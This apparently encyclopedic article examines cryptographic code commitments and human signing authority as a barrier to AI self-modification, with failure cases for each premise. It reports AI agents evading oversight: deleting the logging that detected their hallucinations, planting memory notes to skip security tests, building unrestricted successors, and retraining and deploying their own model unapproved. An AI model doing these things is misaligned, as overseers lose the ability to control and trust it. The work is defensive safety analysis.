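# Code commitments and human signing authority as a barrier to AI self-modification

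## Background: the parts of an AI system, digests and signatures

A code commitment with human signing authority is a proposed safeguard against AI systems that change themselves. Developers compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of an AI system's code and of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A separate check blocks any version whose fingerprint lacks approval, and only authorised people hold the secret keys needed to approve one. The system can still do its work and propose improvements to itself, but it cannot put them into effect.

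The proposal relies on techniques that predate it. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces program signing back to the makers of operating systems; Microsoft announced its Authenticode scheme in June 1996. Ordinary code signing protects a program from outsiders who might alter it on its way to the user. With AI self-modification, the program itself might make the changes, and it may be highly skilled at programming.

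### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its own servers, and employees assign it bug reports. The agent reads the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and submits the result for review. The model is one of several parts of this agent, though people tend to call the whole agent "the model". The parts differ in how often they change.

The weights take up the most space. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. The inference code loads the weights and uses them to compute output from input. The harness is the ordinary software around both that turns a model into an agent. It runs a loop that feeds the model's output back to it as new input, and it includes tools, prompts, permissions and settings. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness places before every task, and the tools are programs that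 the model can call, for example to search files or run tests. Many agents also have a stored memory, made up of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. The context is the text that the model is processing at a given moment.

| Part | Form on the server | Change during normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Large files | None, unless the company trains the model further |
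| Inference code | Program files and libraries | None between software updates |
| Harness: loop, permissions, settings | Program and configuration files | None between updates, provided the agent cannot write to them |
| System prompt | A text file, often a template | The template stays put; the harness may fill in the date or a project name |
| Tools | Local programs, or links to outside services | Local programs stay put; an outside service can change at any time |
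| Stored memory | Files or a database | Frequent, because the agent writes to it as it works |
| Context | Working memory only | New at every step |

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) divide the stack differently in *AuthGuard-R*, a design for robots controlled by language models. They count at least four layers: a user interface, the model that plans, a translator that turns plans into tool calls, and a low-level controller. They warn that security can fail at every boundary between layers.

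A fingerprint works well for the parts that are files and don't change. It works poorly for the stored memory, which changes so often that a fingerprint taken in the morning would be out of date by noon. This agent poses a further difficulty because its job is to edit program files, and its own harness consists of program files.

### Hash functions and digests

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that takes a file of almost any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. A common choice is SHA-256, whose digests are 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the function. SHA-256 first pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It then starts from a fixed value and mixes in one block at a time,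 so each intermediate value depends on every block so far. The value after the last block yields the digest. The length limit is 2⁶⁴ bits, more than two million terabytes, so 140 gigabytes of weights are well within it.

A change of a single bit produces an unrelated digest. Computers store the character 0 as the bits 00110000 and the character 1 as 00110001, which differ only in the last place. Their SHA-256 digests begin as follows:

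- for the character 0: 5feceb66ffc86f38…
- for the character 1: 6b86b273ff34fce1…

The full digests differ in 125 of their 256 bits, about as many as would be expected by chance. Comparing digests can therefore show that a file has changed but not how much, so a corrected typing error in the system prompt looks the same as a complete rewrite.

There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and far more possible files, so some files must share a digest. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. Write H(x) for the digest of a file x. Cryptographers ask a hash function for three kinds of difficulty:

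- Preimage resistance: given only a digest d, it is infeasible to find any x with H(x) = d.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a file x, it is infeasible to find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x).
- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different files x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′).

A coding agent may well write the update that people are asked to approve, so the hash function needs collision resistance as well as second-preimage resistance. Second-preimage resistance makes it hard to find another file with the same digest as a given approved file. But an attacker who also writes the approved file could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one together, adjust both until their digests match, submit the harmless version for approval and swap in the harmful one afterwards. That requires only a collision. Trying files at random, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts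 to match a given SHA-256 digest, but only around 2¹²⁸ to find some matching pair, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday although few share yours.

The whole Bitcoin network of 2015 computed about 300 quadrillion hashes per second. At that rate, even the smaller figure, 2¹²⁸ attempts, would take about 36 trillion years.

### Commitments: binding and hiding

In cryptography, a commitment lets a sender fix a choice now and reveal it later. The textbook analogy is a message in a locked box. The sender hands over the box but keeps the key, and can no longer change the message. A commitment must be *binding*, meaning the sender cannot open it to a different value than the one they chose, and *hiding*, meaning the receiver can learn nothing about the value before the sender opens it.

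A plain digest is binding if the hash function is collision resistant, because opening the commitment to a second value would require a second file with the same digest. It is much weaker at hiding the file's contents. If a company published the digest of a file that contained either "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The usual fix is to add a long random string r and publish H(r, x) instead, keeping r secret until x is revealed.

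A code commitment is a protected or published digest that ties a system to one exact version of its parts. Its most important property is binding, which means that when developers approve Tuesday's version of the coding agent, no other version can pass for it. Secrecy is mostly unnecessary, since the people and machines checking the files already have them. An outsider couldn't reconstruct 140 gigabytes of weights from a published digest, because that would require guessing them.

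A published digest can still reveal some information. Someone with a short list of guesses about the contents of a brief settings file or a confidential system prompt could test each one against the digest, so a company that publishes such digests should add the random string. A published digest of the weights would also let anyone with a leaked copy confirm that it was genuine.

Binding ensures that an edited file has a different digest, but it does not stop a person or a program from editing the file. Someone still has to compare the new digest with the original, and something has to happen if they differ.

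### Signature schemes and unforgeability

A digest carries nobody's name, so approval requires a second tool, the digital signature. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- KeyGen(κ) → (sk, pk). Key generation takes a security parameter κ, which sets the strength of the scheme, and returns a secret key sk with a matching public key pk.
- Sign(sk, m) → σ. Signing takes the secret key and a message m and returns a signature σ.
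- Verify(pk, m, σ) → 1 or 0. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns 1 if they fit together.

Anyone may hold the public key, so anyone can verify. Only the holder of the secret key can sign, and cryptographers make that "only" precise with a game. The attacker knows the public key and may ask the key holder to sign any messages whatever, m₁ to mₙ, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. To win, the attacker must produce a valid signature σ′ on some new message m′. The scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time,

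Pr[ Verify(pk, m′, σ′) = 1 and m′ ∉ {m₁, …, mₙ} ] ≤ negl(κ).

Here negl(κ) is a negligible quantity, meaning that for every positive polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(κ) as κ grows. The attacker's chance of forging one more signature is thus too small to matter, however many signatures the attacker has collected and whatever texts they sign.

The definition of unforgeability under chosen-message attack lets the attacker choose what the key holder signs. A coding agent has nearly this power, because it writes the updates and people sign the ones they accept. Over a year, it might see a thousand signatures on texts it wrote. If the signature scheme is unforgeable in this sense, those signatures do not help the agent sign the next update itself.

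The definition assumes that the secret key stays secret, and it does not cover a key holder who signs something carelessly or under a false impression. It also counts a signature as a forgery only if the message is new, so a signature on last year's version remains valid unless another rule withdraws it.

In practice, the key holder signs a digest rather than the whole file. In Chepuri and Srivastava's scheme, a robot's operator signs H(tag, Encode(M)), where H is the hash function and M is the robot's mission. Encode writes the mission in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. The tag labels the digest's purpose, so that nobody can pass off a digest made for something else as a mission. A company can similarly cover all of its coding agent's files with one signature by signing a manifest, which lists each file with its digest. A weakness in the hash function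 would also weaken this protection, because a signature on one manifest is also valid for any other manifest with the same digest.

### Sameness, approval and safety

If the digest of the coding agent's harness this morning equals the digest recorded last week, the bytes are the same, apart from a negligible chance of a collision. The match doesn't show who recorded the digest or whether the harness was any good to begin with. Kalu and Davis write that checksums "verify content integrity but not origin or publisher identity". An intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded digest can make them match, so a match would not show that the file is unaltered.

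A valid signature on the manifest also shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact version. It is weaker evidence of who that person was or whether they reviewed the files, because the signature would be just as valid if a thief had used the key or if the owner had signed without opening the files.

A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. If training has left the model with a tendency to hide its mistakes, its weights still have a valid digest, and a developer who has not noticed the tendency can sign them in good faith. Chepuri and Srivastava state that a signature does not prove a mission safe or even correctly written, so they put a safety check next to the signature check. Their delivery robot example shows that an action can also be safe without being approved. The user has authorised a trip to Room 101, but an attacker's sign on the wall redirects the robot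 to Room 103. The detour harms nobody, so a safety check lets it through, but nobody with authority approved it. In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed planted instructions like this 109 times, and the signature-based gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The test was small and preliminary, but it illustrates why one would want the check outside the model, since misleading the model did not change what the operator had signed.

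### How well the algorithms hold up

All of this assumes that the underlying mathematics is sound, and algorithms do sometimes fail. Finding a collision in SHA-1, an older hash function with 160-bit digests, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but by 2020 researchers had reduced that to about 2⁶¹, roughly half a million times fewer. NIST has told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures and plans to drop it from its last remaining protocols by the end of 2030. Published collision attacks on SHA-256 have succeeded only against weakened versions, such as one with 31 of the 64 rounds of mixing.

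AI is now used to search for such flaws. This matters more here than in most uses of cryptography, because the AI that the safeguard is meant to restrain could be the one searching. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme then under consideration as a NIST standard. No production system relied on HAWK. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the security loss for one version at 20 bits or more, from a target of 128 to at most 108, which means an attack needs about a million times less computation but is still impractical. The same research also produced an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a widely used cipher. Aumasson thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger. AES is a symmetric algorithm, which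 mixes data repeatedly and uses no public keys, and hash functions belong to the same broad family.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

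In *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) points out that the companies have not said which algorithms are broken or how much computing power an attack would take. The remedy suggests, but does not confirm, that the problem is in public-key methods, which include signatures, and not in hash functions. If so, the safeguard's signatures are more exposed than its digests. A company setting up such a safeguard now has good reason to use ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, the post-quantum signature schemes that NIST approved in 2024. An advantage of SLH-DSA is that its security rests on hash functions, which the digests depend on anyway. The company should also be able to replace the algorithm later. Antipov reports that the NSA is particularly concerned about firmware signatures and hardware trust mechanisms, which are hard or impossible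 to change once a device has shipped.

### Four words for resistance to change

Descriptions of safeguards like this one often use "tamper-evident", "tamper-resistant", "read-only" and "immutable" as if they were interchangeable. They make different promises.

Something is *tamper-evident* if a change leaves a trace that an inspector will find. A digest makes the coding agent's files tamper-evident if the reference digest is stored where the tamperer cannot reach it and someone checks the files against it. The digest does not make the files harder to edit.

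*Tamper-resistant* means that a change is difficult or expensive. A sealed device that erases the signing key when someone forces it open is tamper-resistant, and a well-guarded server room is too, up to a point. How resistant something is depends on the attacker's resources.

Whether a file is *read-only* depends on the user. The agent's account may have permission to read the harness but not to write to it, while an administrator's account on the same machine can do both. If the agent obtains the administrator's password, the harness is no longer read-only to the agent, possibly without leaving any trace of the change in access.

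Something is strictly *immutable* if nobody can change it, and very little in computing meets that standard. Even blockchains, which enthusiasts often call immutable, can be changed. Anyone who controls most of the computing power on an open network like Bitcoin can rewrite its recent entries, and the owners of a private chain can agree to replace any entry. Strict immutability would be undesirable for the coding agent, because its developers have to be able to repair faults. They need files that are read-only to the agent, writable by the developers, and tamper-evident to whoever runs the check.

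## The proposal and the argument behind it

### The worry

Developers test an AI system before they release it and limit what it may do. Both the tests and the limits apply to the version that existed at the time. If the system can later rewrite itself, it may remove the limits or become something nobody has evaluated.

Both happened on a small scale in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent of 2025 that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results. Ivliev (2025), in *An Analysis of Systemic Risk and Architectural Requirements*, reports that the agent was given the task of reducing its "tool-use hallucinations", such as claims to have run a tool that it never ran. One version reached the top score by deleting the logging code that detected the hallucinations. In a separate run of 80 rounds, the share of problems the agent solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real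 software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%, so an evaluation of the original agent would have been a poor guide to the final one. Ivliev adds that even a formal proof of safety lapses after the first unsupervised change, because the proof was about the old program.

The deleted code was a measuring tool, not a serious barrier, and the researchers had built the agent to rewrite itself. A more capable system might decline to do so. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a system would, much like people, have reason to fear more capable systems, including those produced by its own self-improvement. That may make deliberate self-improvement less likely than most forecasts assume. The argument is less reassuring about agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which change themselves because someone has given them that task.

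In March 2024, 24 experts signed a joint statement in Beijing, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing. The statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". On November 30, 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

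Neither document prescribes a mechanism. The Beijing signatories want developers to demonstrate that their systems will not break the rule, and they mention quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do so. They also apply the rule to an AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. Locking one system's files would not prevent it from creating others.

### Three earlier proposals

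*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes locking the critical components of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities in general. The lock would be a distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, which is a record that many computers share and add to only by agreement. Each critical component would have its own identifier, and the ledger would record every use of it. Permission to use a component would be separate from permission to modify its code. Access to the most dangerous algorithms might require consent from two thirds or all of an agreed group of signatories. Carlson takes the idea of locking by default from cell division, where checkpoints stop a cell from proceeding until it passes certain tests.

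People would hold the keys only briefly in this scheme, because Carlson expects AGI to evolve too fast for human review, with generations eventually succeeding one another in fractions of a second. Each generation, perhaps 500 separate AIs, would therefore have to reach a consensus before unlocking the next. The scheme then depends on good values surviving every handover. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) offers a mathematical tool for that step, a kind of proof in which a weaker AI questions a stronger one until the chance of being fooled is very small.

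The 2019 plan consists of eleven axioms and a table of what would go wrong without each one. Carlson acknowledges that the axioms leave much of the implementation open. Carlson also calls ledgers unhackable, which is too strong, since even a blockchain can be altered in some circumstances.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes chips that would run only *proof-carrying code*, programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a stated specification. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. Secure hardware would also enforce "provable contracts", which set the conditions for a device to act, and "provable meta-contracts", which govern how anyone may change those conditions, for instance by a vote.

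A code commitment with human signing authority would be a simple case of this scheme, in which the hardware checks a signature instead of a proof. The chip would then accept any program a key holder has approved, even if nobody has shown that it meets a specification, whereas a chip that checks proofs will accept a program no human has read, as long as it meets the specification.

A proof may be very hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of code. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the program. AI has become far better at finding proofs since 2023, so that part of the plan looks more realistic now. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that other parts don't exist yet. Nobody has a formal specification of "don't harm humans", and they suggest starting with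 easier ones, such as a guarantee that no one can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also expect that provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks. Developers would first have to turn what today's models have learned into ordinary code, which nobody has done for a large model.

The closest forerunner is a short forum post from June 2025, in which Ivliev called for a fixed control layer that an AI could not rewrite. Every action with effects on the world, including updates to the model, would have to pass through this layer, and the layer's code and logs would be tamper-evident. A responsible person would have to sign a readable description of each change to weights, logic or policy before the change took effect. Two independent reviewers would have to agree on the riskiest changes.

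Ivliev offers principles but no design, and does not settle who holds the keys or how anyone would repair a layer that cannot be rewritten. Someone could also sign an innocent description while the files contained something else. Signing a digest of the files prevents this, but a reviewer cannot tell from a digest what the files do, and so needs the description as well.

### The six premises

The case for the safeguard rests on six premises:

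- *Binding*: any change to a listed part changes the digest.
- *Coverage*: the list includes everything that matters to the system's behaviour.
- *Enforcement*: nothing unapproved runs.
- *Custody*: only authorised humans can sign an approval.
- *Understanding*: they sign only what they understand and intend.
- *No substitute*: the system cannot get the same result through another system.

If all six are true, an AI system cannot change how it works, or get the same effect through another system, unless authorised people understand and intend the change.

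Suppose the company's coding agent edits the file that limits which folders it may open. The limit affects the agent's behaviour, so the file is on the list (coverage). The edit produces a new digest (binding). Nobody has approved that digest, so the edited version will not run until someone signs it (enforcement). The signer has to be an authorised developer (custody), who will sign only after working out what the edit does and deciding that it should happen (understanding). The last premise rules out the agent reaching the folders through some other program.

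An old signature stays valid until some rule withdraws it, so "unapproved" has to mean "without an approval that is still in force". Otherwise the agent could restore last year's signed file, and it would still count as approved.

Dropping any one premise breaks the argument, as the following cases show. Each assumes that the other five hold.

| Premise dropped | What could happen | Result of the digest check |
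|---|---|---|
| Binding | The agent prepares a harmless update and a harmful one with the same digest; developers approve the harmless one, and the harmful one takes its place | Pass |
| Coverage | The agent leaves a note in its stored memory, which is not on the list, telling later sessions to skip the security tests | Pass |
| Enforcement | The agent edits its permissions; a monitor logs the mismatch and lets the agent carry on | Mismatch, with no effect |
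| Custody | A build server holds a signing key and signs every update that passes the automated tests, including the agent's own | Pass |
| Understanding | The agent submits 4,000 changed lines as a speed improvement, and a developer signs them unread | Pass |
| No substitute | The agent writes a second agent without restrictions and hands its work over to it | Pass, for the original agent |

Only one of the six failures shows up as a digest mismatch, so a year of clean checks is weak evidence that the safeguard is working. The failures also need different remedies, and progress on one does little for the others. The company might need a stronger hash function, a longer list, a check that blocks instead of logging, a key that only a person can use, smaller updates, or tighter limits on what the agent may start and where it may connect.

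The argument holds only if all six premises are true. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Assuming independence is probably too generous if a capable system is looking for a way around the barrier, because such a system would concentrate on the weakest premise. A false premise removes the guarantee but does not make harm certain, since a file missing from the list, for example, may never change.

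The last premise concerns things outside the locked system, so it is easy to overlook. *Anti-Foom Anti-Doom*, an essay on preventing runaway self-improvement ("foom"), treats building a successor as less constrained than improving oneself. An AI might be able to design a much better system with a quite different architecture even if it could not gain as much by adjusting its own weights. The essay also observes that some precautions restrain self-modification more than succession. A code commitment is one of them, so if a company locked its agent's files but let the agent train and launch other models, the easier route to a more capable system would remain open.

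The earlier proposals differ from this one most on the understanding premise. Carlson doubts that people will have time to review changes. Tegmark and Omohundro think AGIs will probably be able to manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that giving a small group too much power makes it a target. They would rather have hardware enforce precise rules. But someone has to write the rules, and if a vote can amend them, the voters can be persuaded or bribed too. Under their scheme, people would make a much rarer decision about the specification instead of judging each new version. They could take more time over that decision, but a mistake in it would affect every program that the specification lets through.

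How much this counts against human signing depends on how often the agent changes. Developers who update an agent once a month can study each update. If the agent proposes a new version of itself every hour, they will either fall behind or start signing versions without reading them.

### Trust in the mechanism and trust in its purpose

Carlson, and Tegmark and Omohundro, build on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. Two well-known smart contract disasters had different causes. In 2016 attackers drained about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, by using a programming error that better checking of the code might have caught. Better checking would not have prevented the 2022 crash of the Terra currency system, which wiped out about $45 billion in under a week. Terra's code ran as written, but the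 scheme could not hold the currency's value once the public lost confidence in it.

A code commitment can fail in both ways. Binding, enforcement and custody concern the mechanism, much of which engineers can test directly. They can change one byte of the harness and check whether the agent still starts, and they can audit where the keys are and who has used them.

The premises of coverage, understanding and no substitute connect the mechanism to its purpose, which is to keep people in control of what the system becomes. Testing the mechanism cannot establish them. Judging coverage requires knowing what drives the agent's behaviour, which is partly a scientific question about models. Understanding depends on how much attention reviewers have and how well they can follow the agent's work. The no-substitute premise depends on every other system the agent can reach. In the case of the note in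 stored memory, the mechanism works perfectly and the agent still changes its behaviour without anyone's approval.

In the proof-based scheme, too, a sound checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification captures what they wanted.

### What does not follow

If the six premises hold, the tests that developers ran in March still apply to the agent running in June, because nobody has changed it without their knowledge. This is useful only if the tests were good. Neither the argument nor a valid signature shows that the committed version is safe. If the tests missed a dangerous tendency, the safeguard would preserve it. Even an agent that had found its own fault would have to wait for a developer to approve the repair.

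An approved agent can also do harm without changing its own files. It might delete a customer's database using permissions it has had from the start.

Human approval also does not guarantee good judgement or good faith. A developer who takes a bribe to approve an update may fully understand it and intend its effects. All six premises and the conclusion can still be true in that case, because an authorised person did understand and intend the change. Protecting against corrupt or reckless signers requires a separate safeguard, such as a rule that several people must sign.

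Much of the Beijing statement lies outside the argument. Besides autonomous copying and improvement, IDAIS listed four red lines: seeking undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these. A system could cross all four without modifying itself. Deception would also undermine the safeguard, because developers whom a model had misled about an update would not understand what they were signing.

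## What counts as self-modification

People use "self-modification" for anything from a program that rewrites its own files to a chatbot that picks up a user's nickname. The coding agent's developers need a narrower meaning because they have to decide which changes to block. A reasonable starting point is a change that a system causes to the parts of itself that determine its behaviour. People could still disagree about what counts as a change and where the system ends.

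### Three tests for a change

Suppose something about the coding agent is different this week. The developers could apply three tests:

- *Artefact test*: did the bytes of a named part change?
- *Behaviour test*: did the agent's responses change in a way that outlasts the current task?
- *Authority test*: did anyone entitled to approve the change approve it?

The artefact test is the easiest to run because it only requires comparing two digests. For the behaviour test, developers have to give the old and new versions the same tasks many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Even then, the tasks can't cover everything users might ask. For the authority test, developers need a record of who may approve what, and some idea of what the approver thought the change was.

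The table below applies the tests to nine cases, on the assumption that the manifest lists the weights, inference code, harness, prompt template and local tools, but not the stored memory. In every case except the last, the agent acts alone, using access it already has. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model's output without changing the original weights.

| Case | Artefact test | Behaviour test | Authority test |
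|---|---|---|---|
| Editing weights | Changed | Usually changed | Not approved |
| Training an add-on adapter | Original weights unchanged; a new file appears | Changed while the adapter is loaded | Not approved |
| Editing harness code | Changed | Changed, unless the edit is cosmetic | Not approved |
| Changing the system prompt | Changed, if the agent edits the template | Usually changed | Not approved |
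| Writing to memory | Unchanged | Often changed in later sessions | Developers approved the memory feature, but not this note |
| Learning within one conversation | Unchanged | Changed only until the conversation ends | Approved as normal use |
| Installing a tool | A new file, or a new link in the settings | Changed, because the agent can do more | Depends on whether the agent may install tools |
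| Training a successor | Unchanged for the original | Unchanged for the original | Not approved |
| Persuading a human to make the change | Changed | Changed | Approved, at least formally |

The bytes can change without any visible effect on behaviour. This happens when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a code comment, and it can happen with weights too. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-weight model with random noise. When the noise had 20 times the spread of the matrix's normal values, the model solved 70.8% of a set of easy problems, compared with 69.8% before. At 200 times the spread, it solved none. A digest check would report a mismatch in both cases.

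Behaviour can also change while every listed file stays the same, because a model may follow text in its memory much as a computer follows code. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in September 2026. During training, some models had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to resume a long task after the context was cleared.

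*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes updates to "interpreted state" from revisions of executable code. A line in the system prompt telling the agent not to open the payroll folder works only if the model complies, whereas a permission rule in the harness blocks the folder whatever the model does. Text still has measurable effects. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested coding agents given different written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of them revise those values after each round. When agents could revise their values, the gap in average score between the best and worst values shrank to a third of what it was with fixed values.

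The behaviour test excludes learning within a conversation only because the test requires a lasting change. But such learning can easily become lasting. An agent that works out a shortcut on Monday can save it to memory and use it on Tuesday, and some conversations run for days.

If an agent persuades a developer to loosen its permissions, the change passes the authority test because the developer properly authorized it, even if the developer didn't understand it. The argument for the safeguard therefore needs a separate premise about whether developers understand the changes they approve.

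A digest can enforce the artefact test, but only for listed parts. Adding a signature also enforces a narrow version of the authority test, by checking that someone with an authorised key signed this exact version. Neither can enforce the behaviour test, so the developers have to block every unapproved change to a listed file, including harmless ones, and accept that some changes in behaviour will get past the check.

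Judging changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, imagine an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. Each edit looks minor, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's powers. Gertler and colleagues call this "progressive envelope degradation". A developer who compares each version only with the one before might sign all three edits. Comparing the latest version with the last fully evaluated one would make the drift much easier to see.

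### Whose change is it?

None of the three tests settles whether the agent changed *itself*. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If an outside trainer adjusts a model's weights, the model has not modified itself. But if the boundary includes both the model and the training program, the same event can count as self-modification by the larger system. Koch advises stating the boundary and keeping to it, since widening it changes which system is being discussed and does not make the original model any more self-modifying.

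Koch also ranks changes by depth. The shallowest leave the system's organisation as it was. The next level adjusts a low-level rule, such as a weight, and the one after that changes the procedure by which the system controls or revises its rules. The deepest changes alter the criterion by which it judges revisions, and Koch finds no uncontroversial example of these in current AI.

Other definitions depend on which components change or whether someone requested the change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as the ability to alter the components that govern an agent's own learning and decisions. The concern is that an agent could keep performing well in the short term while becoming harder to correct, for example by changing which edits to itself it accepts. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from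 the AI security company Irregular, defines self-modification as an agent changing the deployed model without explicit instructions to train it, update its weights or deploy a new one. Under this definition, an agent that rewrites its weights at a researcher's request is not self-modifying.

A code commitment works without settling this dispute. The check detects a mismatch whether the agent, an intruder, a hurried developer or a failing disk altered the file, and it can block the new version in every case. Developers need to identify the cause only when they investigate afterwards.

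### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that deleted the code for detecting its own hallucinations, is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. An outer program picks an agent from an archive, and the agent edits its own code to produce a new version. The outer program tests that version, adds it to the archive if it works, and picks again. Because the archive holds many versions, the search can return to an old one and branch off from there.

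*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines self-improvement as an agent modifying its own code. This excludes the outer program, so the agents could not change how it archived agents or chose parents for new ones. Such agents change their harness but not the weights of the underlying model, yet the gains can be large. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes another agent that edited its own code and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of coding tasks.

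The Darwin Gödel Machine fails the artefact and behaviour tests in every successful round, as its makers intended. Its result on the authority test is less clear, because the researchers approved the process in advance but nobody approved each version before it ran. A code commitment would require a person to approve each version, which would have meant at least 80 decisions over the 80 rounds of the main run.

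Some other systems let the agent modify more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also modify their own procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. An overnight digest check would come too late to catch those changes before the agent used them.

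### An agent that retrained its own model

The researchers in all of those projects set out to build self-modifying agents. Irregular instead gave an agent an ordinary maintenance job and observed how it did the work.

The experiment used one open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, in two roles. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same files. Companies that host their own models have good reason to use this setup, because reusing one capable model is cheaper than running several.

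The application translated plain-language requests into *kelp*, a query language that Irregular had invented, so the model could not have learned it in its original training. For example, a request to add a column showing each rating minus 1.09 should have produced a command beginning "kelp.alter". The application scored 0% on test queries that Irregular had held back, so any later success would have to come from the agent's repair.

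Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, the evaluation and training tools, and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It could have tried to fix the software around the model, perhaps by adding kelp's rules to the prompt. Instead it concluded that the model was the source of the problem, trained it further on kelp, and put the new version into service. The new version powered both the application and all future instances of the agent.

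How often agents proposed further training depended on the model and its surroundings. They proposed it more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Agents were less reliable at carrying the whole update through to deployment than at proposing it.

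Irregular also found two side effects of such training. The updated model could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. The training could also remove the model's habit, instilled by earlier training, of refusing certain requests. Because the two roles shared one set of weights, both effects reached every service and coding agent that used the model, so a repair to a query translator changed what an unrelated agent would agree to do.

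A code commitment suits this case well. The model's weights and behaviour both changed without anyone's approval, so a check on the weights before loading would have stopped the new model in both roles. Human approval would be harder, because a developer asked to sign the update would see that kelp queries now worked but would learn about the lost refusal only by testing for it. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and separate controls on how people evaluate and approve the result.

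The result is worrying because the agent replaced its own model by acting on a reasonable reading of a vague request, without a hostile motive or a break-in. Its approach was arguably ordinary, since further training is a standard way to teach a model a new language and Irregular had left all the tools within reach.

### One model edits another

Irregular's agent changed the weights by ordinary training, in which an algorithm measures errors on examples and calculates small corrections. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had one model choose the corrections to another (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and asked it to make that model better at mathematics without training it.

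Astra found that the small model tended to get stuck repeating itself, and it weakened the pattern responsible by editing roughly 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. The work took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including nearly five hours waiting out a service failure.

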